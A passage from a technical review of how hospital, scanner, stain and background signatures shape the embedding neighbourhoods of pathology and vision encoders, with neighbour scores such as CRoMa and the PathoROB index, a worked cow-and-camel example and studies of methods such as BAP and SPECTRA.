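Combining tiles does not remove the hospital's signature and might strengthen it. Tissue varies across a slide, but the staining and scanner affect every tile, so a summary of many tiles could keep the signature while mixing healthy and diseased areas. The study used different tissue for tiles and slides, so it does not test this directly.

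The choice of score also matters for PRISM. Its median margin is clearly positive, but its PathoROB index is only 0.281. The typical slide is closer to the right diagnosis from the other hospital than to a wrong diagnosis from its own. The index, however, used only the three nearest neighbours, so it counts just the 10.1% of slides that had an SO or OS neighbour among them, and those slides mostly have OS neighbours.

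In a larger test with 3,000 biopsies, the content label was one of six grades, from benign to the most aggressive cancer. Every encoder now had a negative median, from −0.09 for MOOZY to −0.47 for Prov-GigaPath. Finer labels make the test harder, because a slide from the same hospital with a neighbouring grade can look very similar. But the two tests also differ in their slides and procedure, so Grisi and colleagues do not attribute the decline to the labels alone. MOOZY's lead is uncertain because its training data included the collection that supplied the biopsies.

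### Skin tumours from two hospitals

Meseguer and colleagues tested eight encoders on 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used scanners from different manufacturers. They averaged each slide's tile embeddings, reduced the averages to two dimensions with t-SNE and computed a silhouette score with the hospitals as groups. The score ranged from 0.03 for KEEP, where slides from the two hospitals overlapped, to 0.69 for PLIP, where they formed clear clusters by hospital.

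A score based on a t-SNE map inherits the map's distortions, so the neighbour counts are a useful check. Meseguer and colleagues also computed the original ratio of class matches to hospital matches, using 25 neighbours. Encoders with lower silhouettes tended to have higher ratios (absolute correlation 0.89). The two measures differed most for CHIEF, which had the third-lowest silhouette but only the fifth-highest ratio. The silhouette measures only separation by hospital, so an encoder that separates neither hospitals nor tumour types well can still get a good score.

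All eight ratios were between 0.58 and 0.84. A ratio below 1 does not mean that the hospital had the stronger influence, because with six unequal tumour groups and only two hospitals, a random neighbour would share the tumour type about 20% of the time and the hospital about 51%. An encoder with no information would therefore score about 0.40, and every encoder scored higher.

The results agree well with those from Camelyon. Of the five encoders in both studies, CONCH and Virchow2 were the least affected by the hospital each time, followed by MUSK, UNI and GPFM. KEEP and CONCH, which had the lowest silhouettes, were both trained on captions. Meseguer and colleagues suggest that captions direct an encoder towards biology, but PLIP was also trained on captions, from Twitter, and had the highest silhouette.

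KEEP had the weakest hospital clusters, but with a trained classifier that weighted the tiles of each slide, it reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for Virchow2. The training and test sets both included slides from both hospitals, so these figures do not show how either encoder would perform at a third hospital.

### Nine slides from one hospital

Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench from a single hospital's slides, at Radboud in the Netherlands. It has 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, one per patient. The content labels are mainly benign tissue and Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. The nuisance label is the slide.

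For the seven encoders tested, 55% to 64% of the 50 nearest neighbours came from the anchor's own slide, compared with about 12% expected for random neighbours. Because some Gleason patterns occur mainly in a few slides, matching by pattern alone would raise the expected share, but only to 16%, based on the published tile counts. The slide therefore strongly influences distance even within one hospital.

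This influence is partly biological, because tiles from one slide show the same patient's tissue and share biology beyond the Gleason pattern. Removing all colour from the tiles left the slide easy to identify, so staining colour is not the only cue. The remaining cues could include texture from both the scanner and the tissue itself.

In this dataset too, a weaker slide signature did not mean better performance. Virchow2 had the lowest share of neighbours from the same slide, 55.3%, but a k-NN probe using its embeddings correctly labelled only 47.2% of tiles from unseen slides, tied for the lowest accuracy. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on unseen slides, 59.7%, although its embeddings also made the slide easiest to identify. HistoEncoder received larger tiles than the other encoders, so extra context may explain part of its lead. With only nine slides,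 small differences between the other encoders mean little.

### Disagreement with tests of altered images

Phikon-v2 ranks near the bottom in the neighbour tests but near the top in a test by Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings of twelve pathology encoders, then altered the test tiles, for example with noise, compression, blur or staining changes. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the four best encoders, with EXAONEPath, Virchow2 and UNI2.

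The two results are compatible because a trained linear classifier can give little weight to hospital traces that affect distance. Artificial changes to a tile also don't reproduce every difference between hospitals. In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar embeddings into clusters and kept whole clusters out of training. Virchow2 and UNI2 lost little accuracy, while Phikon and the Hibou encoders lost more. This ranking is closer to the one in the neighbour tests.

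TITAN's results are similarly mixed. Its median margin for prostate slides was −0.30, but *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found it encouragingly robust when researchers deliberately varied the staining and scanner for slides of soft-tissue tumours. It was most robust when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. The experiment varied only two of the ways hospitals differ, so TITAN could cope well with both and still respond to differences in tissue preparation or patients.

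## What a neighbourhood says about a classifier's robustness

Phikon-v2's results show that an encoder with poor neighbours can still support a classifier that handles altered pictures well. A small constructed example helps explain when neighbours predict a classifier's mistakes.

### One embedding and several training sets

Suppose every picture shows a cow or a camel, on grass or on sand. Let s be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let n be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The encoder turns each picture into the embedding (a s, b n), with a² = 0.3 and b² = 0.7. Every embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two pictures with values (s, n) and (s′, n′) is 0.3 ss′ + 0.7 nn′.

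A cow on sand has a similarity of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to a cow on grass and of −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 to a camel on sand. The cosine distances are 1.4 and 0.6, so the CRoMa margin is (0.6 − 1.4)/(0.6 + 1.4) = −0.4. By symmetry, every other picture has the same margin. Anyone relying on a neighbour test would conclude that background dominates distance throughout the collection.

Now train a linear classifier to recognise the animal. It computes the score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c from the two entries of the embedding and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training pictures. To find it, we make w₁² + w₂² as small as possible while giving every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

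a w₁ + b w₂ sn + c s ≥ 1.

If the training set contains all four combinations of animal and background, this condition must hold for each. Averaging the four conditions cancels the terms with sn and s and leaves the inequality a w₁ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = 1/a, w₂ = 0 and c = 0, so the classifier ignores the background and makes no errors.

If the training set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, sn is always 1. The average of the two conditions is a w₁ + b w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are w₁ = a and w₂ = b. The score is then 0.3 s + 0.7 n. A cow on sand scores −0.4, so the classifier calls it a camel, and it calls every camel on grass a cow. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is zero.

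The score and the neighbour margin of the cow on sand are both −0.4 because both equal a² − b². In this example, a classifier trained only on matching pairs therefore fails on the mismatched ones exactly when the neighbour margin is negative. A classifier trained on all four combinations succeeds whatever the margin is, as long as a is not zero.

The type of classifier matters too. A nearest-average classifier computes the average embedding of the training cows and that of the training camels, then assigns each new picture to the closer average. If a share q of the training pictures are matching pairs, the averages are (a, b(2q − 1)) and (−a, −b(2q − 1)). The classifier then mislabels a cow on sand when 0.7(2q − 1) exceeds 0.3, that is, when q is above 71%.

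| Training pictures | Maximum-margin classifier | Nearest-average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally common | no errors | no errors |
| Cows and camels on grass only | no errors | no errors |
| All four combinations, 90% matching pairs | no errors | errs on every mismatched picture |
| Matching pairs only | errs on every mismatched picture | errs on every mismatched picture |

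The embedding and its neighbourhoods are identical in all four rows, so whether the neighbourhoods do harm depends on the training data and the classifier. Real pictures of the same kind differ from one another, and practical classifiers are usually trained to keep their weights small even if that leaves some training errors. The behaviour of such classifiers tends to lie between the two columns.

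### Making hospital and diagnosis coincide

The example implies that performance should drop more for encoders with lower margins when the nuisance factor is correlated with the label in the training data. Grisi and colleagues tested this on the 20 pathology encoders by repeating an experiment from PathoROB. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to recognise the tissue or cancer type from frozen embeddings. Across a series of training sets, they increased how often hospital and diagnosis coincided.

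They measured this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two labels are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. For two equally common diagnoses and two equally common hospitals, V equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of pictures that are matching pairs, so a V of 0.5 would mean that 75% are matching pairs. They changed only the combinations and kept the total for each diagnosis and each hospital the same, so a loss of accuracy could not come from having fewer tumours or fewer tiles from one hospital. They repeated the experiment with 20 random samples and tested each classifier on balanced data.

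To compare losses between encoders, the researchers divided each encoder's change in accuracy by its original margin above chance. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 are both about 17% of the original accuracy, but the first removes all of the accuracy above chance and the second removes about 35% of it. They then averaged the adjusted loss over the range of V.

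The table gives the rank correlation between each neighbour score and this result. A positive value means that encoders with higher scores lost less.

| Dataset | Median CRoMa, known hospitals | Median CRoMa, unseen hospitals | PathoROB index, known hospitals | PathoROB index, unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| TCGA-4x4 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
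| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The prediction works well for hospitals represented in the training data. The correlations are weaker for unseen hospitals. Grisi and colleagues expected this, because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier generalises to new hospitals.

The constructed example suggests a further reason. Suppose a classifier trained only on matching pairs has the score 0.3 s + 0.7 n. For pictures from a new place whose background is halfway between grass and sand, n is 0, so the score is 0.3 s and every answer is correct. If the new place looks like grass instead, the score is 0.3 s + 0.7, and the classifier labels every animal a cow. The harm at an unseen hospital would likewise depend on which training hospital it resembles, and a margin computed on the training hospitals contains no information about that.

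The correlation of 0.64 is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 encoders. If the encoders were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.85. But several are related, so the true uncertainty is larger. H0-mini learned to imitate H-optimus-0, mSTAR learned from UNI, and CONCHv1.5 started from UNI's weights. The panel also includes two versions each of Virchow, Phikon and Hibou, and about half the encoders used some form of DINOv2 training.

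On Camelyon and TCGA-4x4, the margin and the test on known hospitals use the same tiles, which could raise the correlation. This overlap is probably not the main explanation, because the correlation was just as high on Tolkach-ESCA, where the two sets differ. Better encoders may also have both higher margins and more accurate classifiers, which could contribute to the correlation. But the margin was only moderately correlated (0.56) with how well a k-NN probe recognised tissue on Camelyon, so encoder quality measured this way is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

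CRoMa showed no clear advantage over simpler scores in this experiment. The PathoROB index predicted losses about equally well. The accuracy of a k-NN probe at predicting the hospital might also do so, since it ranks the encoders in nearly the reverse order of their margins on Camelyon, but the comparison did not include it.

The four slide encoders fit the pattern only roughly. Averaged over the range of V, MOOZY lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy on the known hospitals, compared with 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. The two encoders with the lowest margins lost the most, but MOOZY lost less than PRISM even though MOOZY's median margin was lower. On slides from another source, MOOZY's accuracy improved slightly as the link grew stronger.

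### When poor neighbours are a false alarm

A negative margin is a false alarm if the classifier that will be used can ignore the nuisance factor. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson demonstrated this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took networks that had learned to rely on backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, and retrained only the final linear layer on a small set with balanced combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose to the level of methods designed to prevent such shortcuts, so the rest of the network had evidently kept enough information about the birds.

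In the constructed example, this corresponds to moving from the last row of the table to the first. The embedding stays the same, but the new training pictures include cows on sand, so the weight on the background falls to zero. The remedy requires correctly labelled pictures of this kind, which a hospital that only sends tumour images cannot supply.

*Connect, Not Collapse* (2022), by Shen, Jones and colleagues, found a related result for changes of domain. They trained encoders on unlabelled pictures from two domains, such as photographs and sketches, using contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. They then trained a classifier with labels from only one domain. The classifier transferred well to the other domain, although the embeddings of the two domains remained separate.

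The second row of the table shows how this is possible. If all the training pictures show grass, the background doesn't help distinguish cows from camels, so the classifier gives it no weight. Changing the background to sand then moves every embedding a long way, but parallel to the boundary between the classes, so the large distance between domains does no harm.

Recent results are consistent with this. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, collected the published accuracies of many domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled pictures from one domain and unlabelled pictures from another. One of their benchmarks, Office-31, contains office objects photographed for Amazon, with a digital SLR camera or with a webcam. They also trained classifiers to tell which domain a picture came from, using embeddings from pretrained networks. For three of the six networks, these classifiers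 separated every pair of domains essentially without error. Even so, the average accuracy on the new domain after adaptation was between 81% and 100%.

This is weaker evidence than a test with a frozen encoder, because adaptation usually changes the network and may bring the domains closer together. Cvejic and colleagues came nearer to such a test with SigLIP 2. They kept its main network frozen and retrained another part, and its failures on matched backgrounds almost disappeared. But the retrained part is more powerful than a linear layer, so a new linear classifier on the original summary vector might not do as well.

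### When good neighbours give false reassurance

The opposite mistake happens when a nuisance factor has little effect on distance but is easy for a classifier to use. Swapping the two values in the example, so that a² = 0.7 and b² = 0.3, changes the margin to +0.4, and even the maximum-margin classifier trained on matching pairs classifies the cow on sand correctly.

But suppose that cows differ from one another much more than patches of grass do, so that the first entry has a variance of 0.05 around its average and the second a variance of only 0.005. On average, a picture is still closer to pictures of the same animal on the other background, at a squared distance of about 1.3, than to pictures of the other animal on the same background, at about 2.9.

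Linear discriminant analysis, another common linear classifier, accounts for this variation by weighting each entry by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Trained on matching pairs, it gives a typical cow on sand a score proportional to 0.7/0.05 − 0.3/0.005 = 14 − 60 = −46, and classifies it as a camel. The background was the more reliable clue in the training data, so the classifier gave it more weight, although it contributed less to distance.

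*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) illustrates how far the results from distances and from trained classifiers can diverge. It examines 13 trained versions of one network that recognises skin lesions. The labelled training pictures came from ISIC and were taken mostly with dermatoscopes (magnifying instruments for examining skin). The other domain was PAD-UFES, a collection of smartphone pictures.

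Tran first tested whether distance could identify the smartphone pictures as unfamiliar. One score was the distance to the tenth-nearest ISIC training picture. Others were distances to the closest class average, with or without an adjustment for the spread of the data. Tran reports each score's AUROC, the probability that a random smartphone picture receives a higher distance score than a random ISIC test picture, where guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROCs were between 0.40 and 0.42, so smartphone pictures tended to lie closer to the ISIC training pictures than ISIC's own test pictures did.

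Probes trained on the same embeddings to tell the two collections apart reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81 on held-out pictures. Reversing the distance scores would raise their AUROC from 0.41 to 0.59, still well below the probes. Someone who looked only at distances could conclude that the smartphone pictures posed no problem, even though the embeddings contained a usable trace of their source. The probes show that a classifier could use this trace, but they do not establish whether the lesion classifier did.

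One part of the network was trained to make ISIC and PAD-UFES hard to tell apart, so a gap between distances and probes is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary encoder. Tran also tested a conventional ResNet-50, in which distance did detect the change of source, with scores averaging 0.83, while the probes reached 0.98 to nearly 1.00. This was a single ResNet-50 with a different design and much longer embeddings (2,048 numbers instead of 16), so the comparison cannot show that the first network's special training caused the difference.

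Distance to the training set also does not show whether cross-nuisance matches are closer than same-nuisance distractors. The smartphone pictures could lie close to the ISIC pictures and still have the wrong lesions as neighbours. Tran found a hint of this, since 62% to 64% of the smartphone pictures were closest to the average for moles, the largest ISIC class, compared with 53% of the ISIC test pictures. But the two collections may contain different shares of moles, so this difference alone is not evidence of mistakes.

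To guard against false reassurance from the neighbour test, a tester can also train a probe to predict the nuisance factor from the embeddings, and check how strongly that factor is linked to the label in the classifier's training data. If the probe fails and there is no such link, good neighbours are much stronger evidence that the classifier will be robust.

### When the neighbours make the decision

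The cases so far used a trained classifier on top of the embeddings, but image search returns the nearest neighbours directly. If a pathologist searches for similar slides and most of the results come from the same hospital as the query but have a different diagnosis, the search has failed. The same applies to a k-NN classifier, as Ramos and colleagues found with their camera set-ups when compression was linked to class.

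Cache-based adaptation of CLIP is a more recent case. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, but its accuracy often falls on unusual pictures. To help, some systems store pictures they have already processed, together with the labels CLIP gave them. For each new picture, the system computes the support for class c as

L(c) = 2 Σ exp(−5(1 − u)),

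where u is the cosine similarity to a stored picture and the sum covers the stored pictures labelled c. It multiplies this support by a fixed weight and adds it to CLIP's own score for the class. A stored picture with a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.74 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.4 adds 0.10, so close neighbours count far more than distant ones.

Most such systems also use CLIP to measure the similarities. Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, tested whether another encoder would do this better. They changed only the encoder that measured similarity. CLIP still made the initial predictions and determined which pictures to store and under which labels, so any difference in accuracy came from the similarities.

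They compared 16 encoders on several collections, including ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because they had fooled a classifier, and ImageNet-V2, a newer version of ImageNet's test set. The table shows some of the results. "Right class" is the share of the ten nearest neighbours with the same class as the anchor, and the gain is the improvement over CLIP alone, in percentage points.

| Encoder used for similarity | Right class, ImageNet-A | Gain, ImageNet-A | Right class, ImageNet-V2 | Gain, ImageNet-V2 |
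|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 67.3% | 19.36 | 48.7% | 3.19 |
| DINOv2-B | 48.9% | 10.27 | 44.4% | 2.12 |
| DeiT-III (supervised) | 46.1% | 8.01 | 55.3% | 5.06 |
| DINOv3-B | 44.6% | 6.49 | 35.6% | 0.78 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 42.8% | 5.52 | 28.3% | 0.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 29.7% | 0.44 | 22.9% | 0.00 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 29.5% | 0.99 | 29.3% | 0.00 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 3.2% | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.00 |

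Across all 16 encoders, the gains rose with the share of neighbours from the right class, with rank correlations of 0.96 on ImageNet-A and 0.94 on ImageNet-V2. These correlations are stronger than most of those for pathology classifiers, as expected, because this system adds up its neighbours' labels directly. DINOv2-L was the best encoder on ImageNet-A by a wide margin, but DeiT-III was best on ImageNet-V2.

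The gains in the table cannot be negative, because Tamim and colleagues chose the best weight for each encoder using the test labels, and a weight of zero was one of the options. When they chose the weight on ImageNet-V2 instead, DINOv2-L still gained 19.16 points on ImageNet-A and the smaller CLIP model gained nothing. With one fixed weight for all encoders, DINOv2-L gained 18.19 points and the CLIP model lost 10.28. Poor neighbours can therefore lower accuracy considerably if they get too much weight.

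CLIP may add so little because it repeats its own mistakes. If it misclassifies a certain kind of frog as a lizard, it may also place a new frog of that kind near the stored frogs it labelled as lizards. CLIP's similarities also lie in a narrow range, which makes close neighbours harder to distinguish from distant ones. Spreading its embeddings more evenly raised its best gain only from 0.44 to 1.07 points, so the narrow range explains little of the difference.

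The share of neighbours with the right class does not show whether the other neighbours share the anchor's background, its style or only its general shape. Finding out would require nuisance labels and a count of SO and OS neighbours.

In practice, the true classes of new pictures are also unknown, so Tamim and colleagues tried using CLIP's predictions instead when choosing an encoder. With the other settings taken from a separate labelled collection, this achieved about 90% of the best possible gain on ImageNet-A and 98% on ImageNet-V2. Across eight collections, the method picked the best encoder for five and fell short of the best gain by 1.48 points on average.

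### Predicting accuracy from distances alone

The Potential Adaptability Score (PAS) attempts a similar prediction for classifiers that will be adapted to a new domain. Diniz and colleagues compute the average embedding of each class in a labelled source domain. For each unlabelled picture from the new domain, d₁ is the cosine distance to the closest class average and d₂ the distance to the second closest. PAS is the average of

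(d₂ − d₁) / d₂

over all the new pictures. It is high if most of them lie clearly closer to one class than to any other. A picture at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.4, and one halfway between two classes scores 0.

PAS had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy after adaptation over four benchmarks and several pretrained networks. Within single benchmarks, the correlation was lower, at 0.81 for Office-Home, 0.78 for Office-31, 0.60 for ImageCLEF and 0.56 for DomainNet. Differences between benchmarks raise the overall figure, because when one benchmark has both higher scores and higher accuracy than another, combining them increases the correlation even if PAS ranks the choices within each poorly. A user working with a particular new domain should expect something closer to the lower figures. For sketches in DomainNet, for instance, the correlation was only 0.35.

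PAS measures how much closer an image is to the nearest class average than to the second nearest. It does not check whether the nearest class is the right one, so it cannot expose a shortcut. With the original values of the cow and camel example, suppose the source domain contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. A new picture of a cow on sand is 0.6 from the average camel and 1.4 from the average cow. Its PAS is (1.4 − 0.6)/1.4 = 0.57, a high score even though the nearest-average rule misclassifies the picture.

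Diniz and colleagues saw a similar problem on ImageCLEF, where a picture of several objects can lie very close to the class of one object when its label names another. They also computed a version of PAS that uses the true label of each new picture. This version predicted accuracy better than PAS on three of the benchmarks, but on DomainNet its correlation was only 0.21, lower than that of PAS. Even with correct labels, distances in the pretrained network can be a poor predictor of accuracy after adaptation.

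The distance between domains alone was a worse predictor of accuracy. The score based on how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart had an overall rank correlation of −0.16 with accuracy, whereas a useful measure would have a clearly positive one. This agrees with the earlier point that the distance between domains matters less than its direction.

### Styles the encoder has already seen

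The training data for an encoder trained on web images probably includes many sketches and paintings. Good results on these styles are therefore weaker evidence that the encoder can handle new styles than people often assume. If captions called both a photograph and a drawing "dog", training had already brought their embeddings together, and a test on drawings would not measure how well the encoder handles a style absent from its training data.

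Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters for CLIP. They started with LAION-200M, about 200 million captioned web pictures from a larger public collection with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural pictures, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining pictures. Using strict classification thresholds, they built LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

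They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five test sets of natural pictures and seven of renditions.

| Training set | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

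Without renditions in training, accuracy on natural pictures hardly changed, but accuracy on renditions fell by almost half. Comparing the first and last rows does not isolate the effect of renditions, because the random selection also contained many ambiguous pictures that LAION-Natural lacked. In the middle row, adding renditions alone recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that their absence caused most of the drop.

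Some of the test sets contained pictures from the wrong domain. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed these, the model trained on LAION-Natural reached only 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on the random selection. Even the 17.8% may slightly overstate the model's ability to handle new styles, because the classifier that selected natural pictures was about 98% precise and could have left up to a million or so pictures of other kinds in LAION-Natural.

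An earlier study removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions. CLIP can therefore still learn the style of sketches after close matches to the test sketches are removed.

Training on photographs helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But the relative loss from leaving out renditions was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which makes it less likely that more photographs alone would eliminate this loss. Published encoders may have been trained on billions of pictures, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

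The study measured how well pictures matched class names, not which pictures were neighbours. Neighbourhoods seem likely to change in a similar way, with sketches of dogs moving away from photographs of dogs. To confirm this, a tester would have to count SO and OS neighbours for models trained on LAION-Natural and on the random selection.

A neighbour test meant to predict how an existing encoder will handle a new scanner may be too optimistic if it uses scanners that were common in the encoder's training data. If the training data are public, the tester can search them for the style or device in question. Otherwise, pictures from a device released after the encoder was trained are a safer choice, because the encoder cannot have seen them.

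## Changing the neighbourhoods and measuring the result

The 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues compared differ in training data, size and method as well as in their margins, so those other differences could explain why some lost less accuracy than others. A stronger test is to retrain one encoder to change which pictures it places close together, then measure its accuracy on tasks not used to tune it. Even this test does not isolate distance, because retraining also changes what a probe can decode, but an encoder's earlier version is a much closer comparison than another laboratory's encoder.

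### Averaging away the background

Zaazou and Thomas designed a method of this kind for backgrounds, called Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP). It has two stages.

1. Cut an object, such as a bird, out of its photograph and paste it onto K random scenes. Embed the K composites with a frozen copy of the encoder, average the embeddings and scale the result to length 1. This is the bird's target vector, t.
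2. Paste the same bird onto new random scenes. Train the encoder f to reduce 1 − cos(f(x), t) for each new composite x.

The averaging relies on each embedding being roughly the sum of a bird vector and a scene vector. The average is then the bird vector plus the average scene vector, which is about the same for every bird and so cannot help tell birds apart. The remaining variance from individual scenes is proportional to 1/K.

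Averaging matters less than this suggests. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 87.1% with K = 1, where the target still contains one whole random scene, compared with 92.1% with K = 16. The second stage probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it gives the same target to many pictures that share only the bird.

For the main tests, Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 birds and K = 10. They then froze the encoder and classified birds zero-shot, using only text labels, and with a linear probe trained on Waterbirds pictures. The background matched the bird in either 95% or all of those training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

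| Encoder | Training | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% matching | Probe, all matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | original | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP | data-matched control | not given | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP | BAP | 72.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | original | 50.9% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | data-matched control | not given | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | BAP | 59.1% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

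The control encoder trained on the same kind of composites for the same time, but it learned to predict "waterbird" or "landbird" instead of matching target vectors. Training on birds against random backgrounds therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the targets add to it by an amount that depends on the starting weights. The table uses a CLIP trained on LAION's web pictures. In a separate comparison starting from OpenAI's CLIP, the control reached 87.4% and BAP 91.1%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

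Zaazou and Thomas emphasise that BAP exceeds 90% even when the probe's training set has no mismatched pictures. But BAP itself trains on many such pictures, because pasting birds onto random scenes puts many waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is also a favourable test for BAP, because its composites use the same sources of birds and scenes as BAP's training. The researchers did, however, keep the Waterbirds validation and test birds out of that training.

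The results on ordinary photographs are therefore more informative. The researchers trained probes on two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, using training photographs that showed every bird on its typical background. BAP raised worst-group accuracy for both pairs by more than 10 percentage points over the original encoders. In the zero-shot test with SigLIP 2, worst-group accuracy for bramblings and bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%.

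One test of BAP used NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied settings. The training data covered vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes, yet worst-group accuracy for cars against trucks still rose by 30 points with CLIP. The encoder had evidently learned something about vehicles in general.

The encoder has to stay frozen afterwards, because worst-group accuracy fell sharply when Zaazou and Thomas let it keep learning from Waterbirds pictures with matching backgrounds. Their index of how far a change of background moves the embeddings fell from 30.4 to 2.2 for CLIP, so the distances changed as intended. They did not count SO and OS neighbours before and after, a count that would have linked the gain in accuracy directly to the neighbourhoods.

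### Random targets

In one control, Zaazou and Thomas skipped the first stage. They drew two random vectors at right angles and used one as the target for all waterbirds and the other for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds, but on CounterAnimal it was 11.7% for bramblings and bulbuls, and 7.1% for ptarmigans and prairie chickens.

Suppressing the background is therefore not enough to make an encoder useful. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the original targets preserve the encoder's information about individual objects, and that random ones destroy it. Failure on these pairs is also likely because all four species are landbirds, and this version of the training rewards the encoder for giving every landbird the same embedding. It could then discard the differences between species that the CounterAnimal test requires. Training with a separate random vector for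 each species would show whether the targets need to come from the original encoder or only need to differ between species.

Lost knowledge doesn't explain the whole result either. Average accuracies were 23.1% and 14.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two birds. A probe that relied entirely on background would also average 50% if the test set had equal numbers of all bird and background combinations. The test pictures may have mostly shown birds on mismatched backgrounds, in which case the probe was still using the background.

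### The cost to scene recognition

BAP also damaged CLIP's ability to recognise places. Zaazou and Thomas ran a zero-shot test on 24 kinds of scene, a few of which, such as igloos and windmills, centre on an object. Average accuracy fell from about 89% to 27%. It fell from 81% to 1% for oceans and from 93% to zero for classrooms, but only from 93% to 81% for igloos.

This test compares pictures with text labels, so a trained probe might still recover some of the scenes. But anyone who needs to recognise both birds and places would have to keep the original encoder too. Zaazou and Thomas suggest using BAP for camera traps, where animals appear in new locations, and avoiding it for tasks such as driving, where the setting helps to interpret an object.

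### The same tissue under different stains

Laboratories can stain and scan nearly identical tissue in several ways, even though they can't separate tissue from its stain and paste it onto another slide. The public PLISM dataset contains thin sections of 46 kinds of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitised with seven scanners. Each of the 91 combinations of protocol and scanner provides tiles from the same 16,278 locations.

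*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses these tiles to train a method called SPECTRA. It leaves the encoder's original weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable ones, equal to less than 5% of the original number. Each training step takes 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For every tile under one combination, the encoder has to find the tile from the same location among all 900 under the other. The main part of the loss is

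−log [exp(cos(u, v⁺)/0.07) / Σ exp(cos(u, v)/0.07)],

where u is the tile's embedding, v⁺ is that of the correct match and the sum covers all 900 candidates. The full version also gives extra or no weight to some of the wrong candidates.

The candidates all share one stain and scanner, so colour cannot identify the match. They also include no same-nuisance distractors, so the loss never compares SO with OS neighbours directly. It still discourages the encoder from recording the stain, because a smaller stain component increases the correct tile's lead in cosine similarity, which lowers the loss. If the stain takes up 70% of an embedding's squared length and is at right angles to the tissue part, that lead is only 30% of what it would be if the whole embedding described tissue.

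The table shows the PathoROB index, averaged over three datasets, before and after SPECTRA. CPTAC is a separate public collection of tumour slides. In its 38 tests, a linear classifier predicts properties such as mutations and tumour grade. The table gives the average AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Encoder | Index before | Index after | CPTAC before | CPTAC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
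| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

Both measures improved for every encoder, and the index sometimes rose sharply. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.023 to 0.775, while the accuracy of a k-NN probe for tissue rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. Most of the original neighbours already had the right tissue type, and the training changed which hospital they came from.

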